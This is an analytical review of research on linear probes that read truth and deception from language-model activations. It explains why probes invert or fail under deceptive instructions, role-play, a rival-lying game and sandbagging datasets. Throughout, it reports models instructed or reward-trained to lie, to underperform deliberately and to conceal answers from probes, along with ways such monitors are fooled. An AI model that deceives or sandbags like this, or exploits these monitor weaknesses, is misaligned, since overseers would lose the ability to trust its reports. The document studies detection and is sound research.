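Refitting a probe under each instruction may not show whether the representation of truth has flipped. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave models factual statements to judge "True" or "False" under three prompts: one told the model to be truthful, one was neutral, and one told it to be deceptive and judge the statement incorrectly. Under the deceptive prompt, the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on simple affirmative statements fell from about 97% to 10%. Other models complied much less. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model still judged 92% of these statements correctly.

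Long and colleagues fitted logistic probes to the Llama model and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma, at the last token before the answer, to predict the answer the model had been instructed to give. The probes were highly accurate under all three prompts, and did best around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. The researchers took this as a sign that the factual signal remains under a deceptive instruction and that later layers change only the choice of output.

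The target cannot support that conclusion. Under the deceptive prompt, the instructed answer is "True" exactly when the statement is false. Reversing all the labels in a logistic regression changes w to −w and leaves the accuracy unchanged. The probes were trained separately under the deceptive prompt, so they would be equally accurate whether they were trained to predict the statement's truth or the instructed answer.

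| Effect of the deceptive prompt on the activations | Refitted probe, scored on the instructed answer | Probe frozen from the truthful prompt, scored on truth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True and false statements keep their sides | Accurate | Accurate |
| True and false statements swap sides | Accurate | Inverted |

Only the last column distinguishes the cases. Long and colleagues describe a single boundary that predicts the instructed answer under all three prompts. If one frozen boundary did this, it would have to rank true and false statements in reverse under the deceptive prompt, a flip they deny in their interpretation. Anyone who knew the prompt could still recover the facts, since the instruction and the instructed answer together determine them.

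Their second measurement used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The average features under the deceptive prompt moved away from those under the truthful prompt, most sharply between layers 10 and 16 of the Llama model, while the truthful and neutral averages stayed close together. These averages include both true and false statements. They show that the model encodes the instruction, but a shift shared by every statement does not change how true statements rank against false ones.

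### Truth in the light of earlier text

Some sensitivity to context is what a truth probe ought to have. Whether "the children are wet" is true of a picture depends on what the picture shows. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested how probes respond when a premise comes before the statement being judged, which they call the hypothesis. The premise effect is

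PE = p(h; q) − p(h),

where p(h) is the probe's probability for the hypothesis alone and p(h; q) its probability after the premise. The effect should be positive if the premise supports the hypothesis and negative if it contradicts it.

On school science questions, a logistic probe at layer 16 of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model gave hypotheses without a premise an average probability of 0.50. Supporting premises raised this to 0.78 and contradicting ones lowered it to 0.24, although the probe had been trained without any premises. But irrelevant text also moved the scores. On average, replacing the premise's letters with random characters shifted the probability 1.04 times as much as the real premise did, and an unrelated premise shifted it 0.90 times as much. Training on examples with premises reduced both figures to about half.

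Schouten and colleagues also marked premises as incorrect, to test whether a model relies on what the text asserts or on its own assessment of the premise. In its later layers, an instruction-tuned version of OLMo followed the assertion more than the version without that training did, even when the assertion conflicted with the model's own assessment. They also shifted the activations of premises in Llama 2 towards "false" along a probe's direction, which lowered the probability of hypotheses those premises supported by up to about ten percentage points. So an earlier sentence's position along such a direction helps determine the positions of later ones.

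This suggests a mechanism for the chakras result, though nobody has tested it there. If the direction represents what is true given the conversation so far, then after a model has asserted the power of chakras for several turns, further claims of that kind would fall on the true side. Questions about sound in space would not shift, because nothing in the conversation bears on them. A story presented as fiction would have less effect, because the model asserts less when telling it.

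Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured the movement geometrically in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each statement they told the model either to support or to refute it, and subtracted the activation before the false response from the one before the true response. They did this with and without a relevant passage in the prompt and took the angle between the two difference vectors:

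θ = arccos( v_c · v_n / (|v_c| |v_n|) ),

where v_c is the difference with the passage and v_n the difference without it. A direction frozen from v_n would invert on v_c when θ exceeds 90°.

The average angle was near 90° in early layers, fell sharply towards the middle layers, then levelled off or rose again, depending on the dataset. Passages that contradicted what a model had learned in training produced larger angles than passages that agreed with it. In the last layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama, contradicting passages turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees further than random text did. The passages also tended to lengthen the difference vectors, and in the two smaller models this was the main difference between relevant and irrelevant text.

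The angle θ measures how context changes the contrast between supporting and refuting a statement, but it provides little information about truth as such. Reversing a statement's truth label reverses both v_c and v_n, so θ would be the same even if every label were wrong. An average angle below 90° can also include individual statements with angles above 90°.

### A new belief, a role or the wrong feature

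Lampinen and colleagues favour the interpretation that the activations reorganise to suit the role the model is playing at the moment. Gemma's answers and activations changed together, so the most literal interpretation of the conversation results is that it came to believe what it had been saying. The researchers think this unlikely because the scores followed the speaker in the two-sided argument and moved back after one critical exchange, and text that Gemma hadn't written had about the same effect as its own.

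But giving a model a role doesn't always have this effect. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model play historical figures such as Darwin. They used a probe to score false claims that the figure would have accepted, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light. Prompts and biographical examples made the model speak in character but hardly changed how true it represented these claims to be. For methods that retrain the model, the table shows the rise in score on a scale where 0 is the average score for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. The last column shows how often the model stood by a false claim when the user challenged it.

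| Training | Rise in truth score | Claims defended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers written in character | +0.05 | 14% |
| Deeper character training | +0.12 | 62% |
| Narrow harmful data that made the model broadly misaligned | +0.28 | 56% |

The last row concerns different falsehoods, such as denials of historical atrocities, so it isn't strictly comparable to the others. Still, none of these rises would move an average falsehood halfway to the true side. A reversal like the one in Gemma also requires the scores of true answers to fall, and the lighter methods did not lower the scores of modern truths that the historical figure would have rejected.

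The two studies differ in several ways that might explain this. Sturgeon and colleagues scored separate statements in the user's turn, whereas Lampinen and colleagues scored the model's answers to questions. This difference alone is probably not the reason, because placing the statements in the model's turn did not substantially change the results. Unlike a description of Darwin, the conversations also contained the model's own repeated assertions on the subject.

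The remaining possibility is that the probe never measured factuality, only something that correlates with it in ordinary text. Von Klinski and colleagues provide some support for this with a test that resembles opposite day, in which the prompt contains wrongly answered questions and a rule that rewards wrong answers. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama, a probe fitted on plain true and false statements, including negated ones, kept an AUROC of 0.982, while one fitted on instructions to be honest or dishonest fell to 0.399. Whether this sort of prompt inverts a probe depends heavily on the probe's training data.

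The first of these probes had avoided only one wrong feature. In another test, the instructions ask for an answer in square brackets, but the correct sum is in round brackets and the wrong one is in square brackets, so only the wrong answer follows the instructions. The statement probe had an AUROC of 0.070 on this test, and a version adapted to chat scored 0.105. Eight of the nine existing probes in the comparison fell below 0.5, and the ninth was inverted on the ordinary persona answers. The researchers' own probe, which adds a third topic and questions whose prompt demands the wrong answer, scored 1.000.

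Lampinen and colleagues had similarly added opposite day when they refitted their probe, but it still inverted. The choice of model doesn't explain the different result, because the new probe from von Klinski and colleagues also stayed above 0.9 on persona answers from the same 27-billion-parameter Gemma. Von Klinski and colleagues used prompts that named the wrong answer outright, applied their probe to the marker that ends the model's turn instead of the word "Yes" or "No", and tested only single exchanges. They leave long conversations to future work, so it is unclear whether a probe that resists a one-line persona would also resist a long conversation about chakras.

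The experiments on Gemma do not show which interpretation is right either. Lampinen and colleagues point out that they studied few conversations and few concepts, because each conversation needs its own set of questions. They took their readings after the answer, so they could not check whether the probed direction influences what the model says. The steering experiment did not test this, because it used a different direction at a different token. Asking the question might also change the role the model is playing. They did not establish how the change comes about inside the model.

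## An ally and a rival: when the truth and the expected answer coincide in training

Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their probe had learned the expected answer instead of the true one. Jayabahu tested this kind of ambiguity in a game where the researcher knows both the true and the expected answer on every trial, and so can score a probe against each.

The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model is supposed to tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite value. In the main version, the user also supplies a code with one letter for each value, and the model replies with a single letter. The letters and their meanings change on every trial.

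Some models learned the game through reinforcement learning, with points as the reward. They earned 1 point for telling an ally the truth and lost 1 for lying to one. With a rival, they earned 1.5 points for lying and lost 2 for telling the truth. Other models had no such training and followed an instruction in the system prompt to deceive rivals. In both cases, Jayabahu fitted a logistic probe at each layer to the activation at the last token of the prompt.

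### One trial, two roles

In one pair of trials, the system prompt sets an "access flag" to 1, and the code uses L for 0 and K for 1. The two prompts differ only in whether the user is an ally or a rival. Each trial has four labels.

| Label | Meaning | Ally trial | Rival trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truth | The secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | The value the rules call for | 1 | 0 |
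| Letter | Whether the prescribed letter comes first (0) or second (1) in the alphabet | 0 (K) | 1 (L) |
| Actual answer | The value the model reports | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

Without the code, the model would answer "0" or "1", and a probe applied just before the answer might detect only the digit about to be output. Redrawing the letters on every trial makes the letter almost uncorrelated with the prescribed answer. But the code does not separate the first two labels, which are equal on every ally trial and opposite on every rival trial.

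### Two AUROCs that sum to one

Suppose a developer uses only ally trials and fits one probe to predict the truth and another to predict the prescribed answer. Both fits use the same activations and labels, so they return the same w and b. Jayabahu calls it "perfect aliasing" when two labels agree on every example in the fitting data.

Now apply this single probe to rival trials. There, bit 1 means a prescribed answer of 0, so scoring the probe on the prescribed answer instead of the truth swaps the positive and negative examples. Like a change of sign, the swap turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a. Therefore

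AUROC(truth) + AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1.

For example, suppose two rival trials with bit 1 score 0.4 and −1.2, and two with bit 0 score 1.5 and 0.1. The trial with bit 1 scores higher in only one of the four pairs (0.4 against 0.1), so the AUROC is 0.25 for the truth and 0.75 for the prescribed answer.

The equation holds for any scores, so confirming it in an experiment reveals nothing about the model. But it does change how to interpret a low AUROC for truth. A value near 0 could mean that the model hides the truth from the probe, but a good probe for the prescribed answer would produce the same value. Testing on held-out ally trials can't distinguish these explanations because the two labels match there too.

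This is the XOR mechanism from the section on negation, with the user's role in place of polarity. A difference-of-means probe fitted on allies reverses sign on rivals if the model represents the prescribed answer more strongly than the truth. The labels don't determine which of the two is stronger, so the outcome can vary between models and layers.

### From 0.006 to 0.969

The table gives AUROCs for truth at the final layer, on about 150 held-out rival trials per model. The first row for Gemma-2-9B is an average over three training runs.

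| Model | Rival trials answered falsely | Probe fitted on allies | Probe fitted on both roles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reward-trained | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained with larger steps and batches | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
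| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained with the original settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, reward-trained | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

In the first five rows, the ally-fitted probe ranks nearly all rival trials backwards, although the bit is still readable from the same activations (last column). The inversion appears late in the network. In one Gemma run, the ally-fitted probe reached 1.000 at earlier layers, then dropped to 0.354 at layer 26 of 42 and 0.008 at layer 27.

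Splitting the trials by the secret bit shows that the last two models told every rival the same value. The Llama model always said 1, so it told the truth whenever the bit was 1 and lied whenever it was 0. Mistral always said 0. Both models lied to rivals about half the time only because each value came up about half the time.

A probe for the prescribed answer would still invert on these two models, and a probe for the actual answer would score 0.5, since that answer never varies on rival trials. The observed 0.815 and 0.969 fit neither. The ally-fitted probe may combine the truth with the model's actual answer. If the model gives every rival the same answer, the answer component shifts all the scores equally and the truth determines the ranking. If the model always lies, that component works against ranking by truth. Jayabahu did not run the comparison that could test this, using trials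 where the actual answer differs from the prescribed one.

How often a model lies doesn't predict the inversion well. In three training runs on Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's final-layer AUROC stayed at 1.000 until the model was lying on more than 90% of rival trials, then fell below 0.1. An instructed Mistral model lied on every rival trial and its probe still scored 0.970, but it also gave allies the wrong answer about half the time. The probe inverted in every recorded case where the model told allies the truth at least 98% of the time and lied to rivals at least 99% of the time.

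Unequal reliability also gave the false impression that reward training concealed the truth in a way that instructions did not. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe scored 0.000 after reward training but at least 0.985 on an instructed model. However, the instructed model lied on only 73.5% of rival trials and answered correctly on 90.2% of ally trials. When Jayabahu compared eight pairs of Gemma and Qwen models that all followed the rules perfectly, the probe scored 0.000 on both members of every pair.

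### A bit the model has to work out

The secret bit is written in the prompt, so a probe fitted on both roles may only be detecting a copy of it. In a harder version of the game, the model has to infer the bit. For example, queue P might hold 74 items and queue Q 21, with the bit defined as 1 if P holds fewer than Q, so the bit is 0. Other prompts use "more than", so inferring the bit requires both knowing which queue is longer and reading how the rule is worded.

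On an instructed Gemma-2-9B, the probe fitted on both roles was at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. Separate probes perfectly detected which quantity was larger and which rule applied at layers 8 and 16. A linear probe can't combine two such features into their XOR, so its success at layer 24 suggests that the model had computed the comparison by then.

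The ally-fitted probe had an AUROC between 0.374 and 0.551 on this task. On an instructed Qwen2.5-14B, it fell to 0.285 at layer 40, where the probe fitted on both roles reached 1.000. These inversions are much weaker than the AUROC of 0.006. The models also played less consistently. They lied on 54.5% and 63.9% of rival trials and answered 73.3% and 86.3% of ally trials correctly. Three attempts failed to train a model by reinforcement learning to lie only to rivals about an inferred bit. The near-zero AUROCs therefore come only from games in which the prompt states the answer.

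The inferred task also has a second kind of aliasing. If every prompt in the fitting data uses "more than", the bit always equals "the first quantity is larger". A probe fitted on such prompts scored 1.000 on new prompts with the same rule, but exactly 0 at layers 16 and 20 when the rule was "fewer than". Fitting on both allies and rivals would not remove this ambiguity, because the comparison rule would still be the same in every prompt.

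### Two probes, one set of rival trials

Long and colleagues refitted their probes under each prompt, which left open whether the representation of truth had flipped. Jayabahu compared refitted and frozen probes on an instructed Llama-3.1-8B, using 15 wordings of the instruction about rivals. These ranged from a suggestion to consider whether revealing the value was wise to an order to lie every time. The model's weights stayed the same, and this version of the game had no letter code.

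Probes refitted on each wording's ally trials had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials. A probe trained on the standard wording and then frozen scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival trials from the other 14 wordings. The gap was largest for the strictest wording, where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same rival trials. Both classified every held-out ally trial under that wording correctly, so the usual validation test would not show which probe was better.

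An invented example shows how this can happen. Let each activation be two numbers, one for the truth and one for the prescribed answer. Under the standard wording, ally trials average (1, 0.5) when the bit is 1 and (−1, −0.5) when it is 0. A stricter wording raises the size of the second number from 0.5 to 1.2. On rival trials the second number has the opposite sign, so under the stricter wording they average (1, −1.2) for bit 1 and (−1, 1.2) for bit 0. Ignoring a common factor, the difference-of-means probes score these averages as follows.

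| Probe | w | Ally, bit 1 | Ally, bit 0 | Rival, bit 1 | Rival, bit 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen from the standard wording | (1, 0.5) | 1.6 | −1.6 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Refitted on the stricter wording | (1, 1.2) | 2.44 | −2.44 | −0.44 | 0.44 |

The number for the truth is the same under both wordings. The refitted probe inverts because it puts more weight on the other number, which the stricter wording strengthened. So its low AUROC reflects changes in both the activations and the probe, and nobody could separate the two from the AUROC alone. In the real experiment the activations also differed between wordings, and from layer 16 on they differed more on rival trials than on ally trials.

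Matching the prompts by how often the model lies doesn't solve the problem. Under two of the wordings, the model lied on 80.3% and 80.5% of rival trials, yet the refitted probes had AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.080. Among all 12 pairs of wordings with lying rates within five percentage points of each other, the median difference between refitted AUROCs was 0.335. For the frozen probe, the median difference was 0.025 across the ten pairs that had frozen scores.

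A frozen probe can also give misleading results. Jayabahu fitted a probe on both roles in the stated-bit game, froze it, and applied it to inferred bits in the reward-trained Gemma. Its AUROC fell as low as 0.282, although a probe refitted on the new task reached 1.000. Refitting tests whether any direction separates the labels in each condition, while freezing tests whether one direction keeps its sign across conditions. Jayabahu recommends reporting both the frozen and refitted results.

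### Fitting on both roles

When the fitting data include rival trials, the labels for the truth and the prescribed answer are no longer identical. The resulting probe scores 1.000 for every model in the table above, but it was trained on about 700 examples, compared with about 350 for the ally-fitted probe. Jayabahu did not compare the two probes using equal numbers of examples, so the results don't show how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels. More ally trials could not have separated the labels, though they might have changed which direction the regression found.

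In four reward-trained models, the cosine between the old and new probe directions was between 0.53 and 0.59 at the final layer, an angle of 54 to 58 degrees. In the early layers, the directions were nearly identical. The new probe is therefore not the old one with its sign reversed, which would give a cosine of −1.

The directions also differ in their effect on the model's answers. On rival trials with bit 1, the instructed Gemma answered truthfully 42% of the time. Adding the ally-fitted direction at layer 32 gave rates from 16% to 93%, depending on the strength and sign used. The direction fitted on both roles gave rates only from 37% to 52%, and in the reward-trained Gemma it made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. The ally-fitted direction plausibly has a larger effect because it contains more of what later layers turn into the answer. But the intervention pushes every trial the same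 way, so it may only bias the model towards saying 1 or 0. It therefore can't establish that the model uses the truth represented along either direction.

The biggest practical obstacle is that the remedy needs rival trials labelled with the truth, and a developer monitoring a model that hasn't yet been caught lying may have none.

### Alice and Bob

Without labelled lies, a developer has to hope that a probe fitted where the model is truthful will track the truth elsewhere. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) found that such probes often did. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models that answered correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and made a systematic error when it contained Bob. When the prompt contains Bob, for instance, a model trained on addition accepts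 a sum whose first digit is one too high, and a model trained to say whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere bases its answer on the city's longitude.

Mallen and colleagues fitted probes on Alice's prompts and noted the same ambiguity: a probe might find the correct answer or "what the model will output". They tested the probes on Bob's prompts and measured

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

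The ceiling, which averaged 0.89, is the AUROC of a final-layer probe fitted and tested on Alice's prompts. The floor, which averaged 0.53, is the AUROC of a final-layer probe fitted to Bob's answers on Bob's prompts and scored against the truth. The best method, logistic regression on pairs of prompts with the true and the false answer appended, recovered 89% of the gap, for an AUROC of about 0.85. Ordinary logistic regression at the last token of the prompt recovered 81%. The best method recovered 75% when it was fitted only on easy questions and tested on hard ones.

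Bob's rule often gives the right result by luck, so his answers are not the opposite of Alice's. A probe that followed Bob would average about 0.53 instead of 0. The quirky models are therefore less likely to produce a dramatic inversion, and a probe that has stopped tracking the truth can still average slightly above chance.

The choice of layer also mattered. Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer where the probe's margin over 0.5 on held-out prompts of the training kind was at least 95% of the best layer's. Probes in middle layers usually tracked the correct answer, while those in later layers sometimes tracked Bob's. Jayabahu's ally-fitted probes also worked at some earlier layers and inverted at later ones. Choosing an earlier layer is easier than fitting on both roles because it needs no labelled lies. But it would not have fixed the ally-fitted probe on Gemma's inferred bits,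 which scored no higher than 0.551 at any layer tested.

Another option is to detect when the model has left the conditions in which the probe was fitted. A detector fitted only on Alice's easy questions distinguished Bob's hard questions from hers with an AUROC of 0.95. In a follow-up, the research group EleutherAI replaced the two names with varied sets of names, some of them unseen in training, so that the detector couldn't rely on the word "Bob". The best average AUROC was 0.87, or 0.94 if the detector could also use unlabelled test data. Such a detector could alert an operator that the probe's sign may be unreliable, but it doesn't identify the correct sign.

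### When the labels agree most of the time

Perfect aliasing is the extreme case of a common shortcut. Many deception datasets use the label "the prompt told the model to deceive" in place of "the model lied". If honest and deceptive instructions are equally common and each answer is either true or false, the two labels agree at the rate

γ = ½ [(1 − d_h) + d_d],

where d_h is how often the model lies when told to be honest and d_d how often it lies when told to deceive. In one of Jayabahu's tests, Llama-3.1-8B lied on 11.8% and 68.8% of trials respectively, so the labels agreed 78% of the time. Gemma-2-9B obeyed both instructions perfectly, so they agreed every time.

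Only trials where the two labels disagree can show which one a probe follows, and an obedient model produces few of them. If a model obeys a deceptive instruction 95% of the time, a researcher needs about 500 trials with that instruction to expect 25 truthful answers. With five wordings of the instructions, Gemma disobeyed often enough for a test. Probes fitted to detect the deceptive instruction had an AUROC of 0.607 on its actual lies when one wording was held out and 0.080 when another was.

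### Correct, or believed correct

Truth probes face a similar ambiguity when a model writes its own answers, because a probe may track whether an answer is correct or whether the model believes it is. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated correctness from the model's judgement in four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered maths problems and questions about which actor played a film character, eight times per question. For each question with at least one correct and one wrong answer, Lu picked one of each and asked the model in a separate turn whether it believed each answer was correct. Lu kept only pairs in which both judgements were confident, so the results don't show how often correctness and judgement conflict in ordinary use.

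The conflicts are correct answers that the model rejects and wrong answers that it endorses. A difference-of-means probe fitted only on correctness in one subject ranked the wrong, endorsed answers above the correct, rejected ones in the other subject. This happened in all eight transfers, with AUROCs of 0.567 to 0.874 for the reversed order.

The two labels were far from perfectly aliased. From the published counts, they agreed on 55% to 75% of answers, depending on the model and subject. Let v be the direction for correctness, u the direction for the model's judgement and g the rate of agreement. Since half of the answers are correct, and leaving aside any interaction between the two, the fitted direction is

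w = v + (2g − 1) u.

This is the formula from the section on negation, with agreement, g, in place of the share of affirmative statements. Aliasing is perfect when g = 1. At g = 0.6, the weight on judgement is only 0.2, and if v and u were at right angles, u would have to be more than 2.2 times as long as v for the probe to reverse sign on the conflicts.

Lu also removed this imbalance by averaging the correct-minus-wrong difference among endorsed answers with the same difference among rejected ones, which should cancel u and leave only v. This balanced direction still ranked the conflicts in reverse when tested on the other subject, with AUROCs for correctness of 0.167 to 0.441. Within a subject, the AUROC was also below 0.5 in seven of eight cases. Unequal proportions therefore can't be the whole explanation. More likely, v and u overlap, so even a balanced correctness direction responds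 strongly to the model's judgement.

A regression on all the answers, comparing those to the same question, shows where the ranking fails. The table gives the average scores the regression implies for Llama-3.1-8B when the balanced direction comes from maths and the answers concern films. The scores are in units of roughly one standard deviation.

| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
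| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer | +0.68 | −0.26 |
| Wrong answer | +0.43 | −0.85 |

Correct answers score higher than wrong ones in both columns, and the regressions imply the same for all eight transfers. The ranking reverses only when a wrong answer the model endorses (0.43) is compared with a correct answer it rejects (−0.26). Flipping the probe's sign would fix that comparison but make the comparisons within each column wrong. Jayabahu's rival trials fail differently because the ranking is reversed within a single stratum, and flipping the sign corrects it.

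The direction for the model's own judgement transferred between subjects in every case, with AUROCs of 0.572 to 0.928. A correctness probe that works on a new subject may therefore work because it detects the model's judgement of its answers, and it would then be least reliable on confident mistakes. An operator can tell from the prompt whether a user claims to be a rival, but can't identify the confident mistakes without knowing which answers are wrong.

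## Role-play, insider trading and sandbagging: moving a deception probe between datasets

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research tested whether deception probes work on kinds of lie they weren't fitted on. They fitted logistic probes to layer 22 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, using two kinds of training data. One pairs an instruction to be honest with an instruction to be deceptive, each followed by the same statement. The other consists of responses to simple role-play scenarios that give the model an opportunity to lie. They scored each response by averaging the probe's output over its tokens.

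Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also tested their probes on lies that were less artificial. In the insider-trading scenario, the model plays a trader who uses inside information and then has to decide whether to admit it in a report. In the sandbagging scenario, a prompt tells the model to underperform deliberately on some questions and answer the rest normally. The published AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the cut-off set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the main probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. They still considered this too weak for a robust defence, and found probes reacting to scenarios that were merely about deception.

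### Thirty transfers, eleven below chance

In 2026 a researcher repeated the test on five smaller models, three Llama and two Gemma. The researcher first recalculated Apollo's nine published AUROCs from its released scores and got exactly the same values. The researcher then ran Apollo's released responses through each small model, averaged the activations over each response at the same relative depth, and fitted one logistic probe per dataset.

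On held-out examples from their own dataset, the probes had a mean AUROC between 0.88 and 0.91. Testing each model's three probes on the other two datasets gives 30 transfers, with a mean AUROC of 0.468. This mean is close to chance, but it combines transfers of opposite sign. Nineteen of the 30 were at or above 0.5, while all five from role-play to sandbagging were far below it. Without those five, the mean is 0.52.

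| Model | Role-play, held out | Sandbagging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.863 | 0.205 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.908 | 0.221 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.936 | 0.157 |
| Gemma-2-2B | not reported | 0.186 |
| Gemma-2-9B | not reported | 0.273 |

The standard errors on sandbagging were at most 0.016, so random variation in which test responses were sampled can't explain these values. But the five results don't independently confirm each other, because every model processed the same text.

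Multiplying the scores by −1 would give AUROCs from 0.73 to 0.84. But a developer can't know that the sign needs changing without labelled examples of sandbagging. If the scores on new responses formed two clusters, around −1 and +1, they would look the same whether the lies were in the lower cluster or the upper one.

A few labels would be enough to detect the reversal. If the true AUROC is 0.2, a sample of ten lies and ten honest answers would give an AUROC below 0.5 more than 99% of the time. But the lies in the sample have to be of the new kind, which the developer may never have caught.

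### The same two datasets at another layer

Yoo and Skapars used the same two datasets. On Llama-3.1-8B, their ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.61 on deliberate underperformance, compared with 0.157 in the replication. They rescaled every activation coordinate and read layer 15 of 32, which is deeper than the replication's layer, 27.5% of the way through the model. Their labels also differed. After dropping ambiguous responses, they had 246 deceptive and 375 honest sandbagging responses, compared with 420 and 512 in the replication. Nobody has varied these choices one at a time, so it is unclear which removed the inversion.

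One of their comparisons shows how an inversion can arise. They picked the principal components with the largest weights in a probe fitted on sandbagging, then refitted the weights on role-play. The resulting probe scored below chance on sandbagging. The components carried information about the label in the sandbagging data, but the weights learned from role-play combined them wrongly.

They also tried choosing components without any labels from the new task. A language model read the role-play examples at the two ends of each component, described the contrast, and rated how likely it was to help detect deception elsewhere. Keeping the 19 top-rated components raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on insider-trading reports, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. Some of the useful contrasts were fairly general, such as denying something versus giving details.

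The replication used small models, but inversions also occurred in a 70-billion-parameter model. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B with the model's own lies from Liars' Bench, a public collection of lies and honest answers by four open models. They fitted one probe on each of five Liars' Bench datasets and another on a set of instruction pairs. At layer 40, the probes averaged 0.983 on their own dataset and 0.732 on the others, with 6 of 30 transfers below chance. The larger model and the use of its own text may both have helped the probes transfer, but the datasets also differ from the replication's.

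The dataset on which the probe inverted depended on the layer. On questions where the model falsely denies having hazardous knowledge, a probe fitted on instruction pairs scored 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40. But at layer 40 it inverted on insider trading. A developer who chose the layer using only the knowledge questions would therefore have picked layer 40 and introduced the inversion on insider trading.

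### A fixed answer and the last four tokens

Apollo's role-play data are free dialogue, whereas its sandbagging data are multiple-choice questions with a structured answer protocol. Probes fitted and tested on sandbagging scored 0.99 to 1.00 on every small model, including the one with 1 billion parameters. This model probably doesn't know many of the answers, and it didn't write any of them. The labels record what the 70-billion-parameter model did. The near-perfect score therefore suggests that the probes used some difference in the text other than a deliberate mistake.

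A follow-up by the same researcher tested whether format caused the inversion. It compared each original sandbagging response with a version reduced to one fixed sentence giving the selected answer. It also varied which tokens were averaged. One probe averaged over the whole response in both fitting and testing, and another averaged over the last four tokens. The researcher settled the design on two other models before running the main test on 912 responses with Llama-3.2-3B.

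| Tokens averaged | Original response | Fixed sentence | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The two changes differ by 0.400, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.448. The researcher later found that the code had presented some role-play responses as new messages instead of as continuations of the assistant's message. Correcting this changed the difference to 0.395.

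The probe for the last four tokens didn't invert on the original responses, so the inversion isn't a fixed property of the two datasets. It depends on the choice of tokens, but that choice also changes the probe's direction, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reading different tokens from that of fitting a different probe. Apollo's released configurations left the model's earlier reasoning out of the score, whereas whole-response averaging included it. This is another reason not to treat the replication as refuting Apollo's figures.

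Format still explains only part of the result. Removing only the protocol tags made no meaningful difference in exploratory tests, so the tags alone are an unlikely cause. The fixed sentence removes the reasoning as well as the formatting, shortens the response and moves the answer. With whole-response averaging, it had almost no effect on Gemma-2-9B. Both probes also stayed below 0.5 on the fixed sentence, where only the selected answer varies. The signal they detected there must come from that answer or from the question and instructions, which can still affect activations at later tokens.

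The question's source may be a more important hidden stratum than its format. The sandbagging questions come from MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge, and WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. Among the 912 responses, only 21 of the deceptive ones answer MMLU questions and only 29 of the honest ones answer WMDP questions. A score based on the source alone separates deceptive from honest responses with an AUROC of 0.946.

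So about 89% of the pairs in the AUROC compare a deceptive WMDP answer with an honest MMLU answer, and only about 10% compare answers from the same source. The original AUROC could be 0.221 because the role-play probe gives lower scores to questions about hazardous topics. That overall value is compatible with any AUROC from 0 to 1 within a source. The fixed sentence caused the rise and fall in each source separately, so the source can't fully explain those changes. Testing whether the probe ranks sandbagged answers below honest ones would require comparing answers from the same source, but with only 21 and 29 examples of the rarer kinds, the estimate would be imprecise.

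### When the dataset is the label

Source and label can overlap even more completely in the data used to probe for other concepts. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) examined claims that language models represent deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (inferring the best explanation) differently. They gave 250 questions of each type to Qwen3-14B, drawing each type from a different benchmark. A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

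The probe could equally have been identifying the benchmark. The abductive questions had two answer options and the others had four, so counting options is enough to recognise one class. The probe remained nearly perfect with only the four-option questions, so vocabulary, subject or style could also reveal the source.

Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to predict each activation from its benchmark, its number of options and the length of the response. They subtracted the prediction and fitted a new probe to the remainder. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. They concluded that format accounted for the entire separation.

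This conclusion goes too far, because every deductive question came from one benchmark and every inductive question from another. Subtracting the part of the activation that depends on the benchmark therefore also subtracts any average difference between types of reasoning, so accuracy would fall to chance even if the model represented reasoning perfectly. The experiment does show that the original 100% accuracy is no evidence for such a representation. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher needs several types of reasoning in the same format, or one type in several formats.

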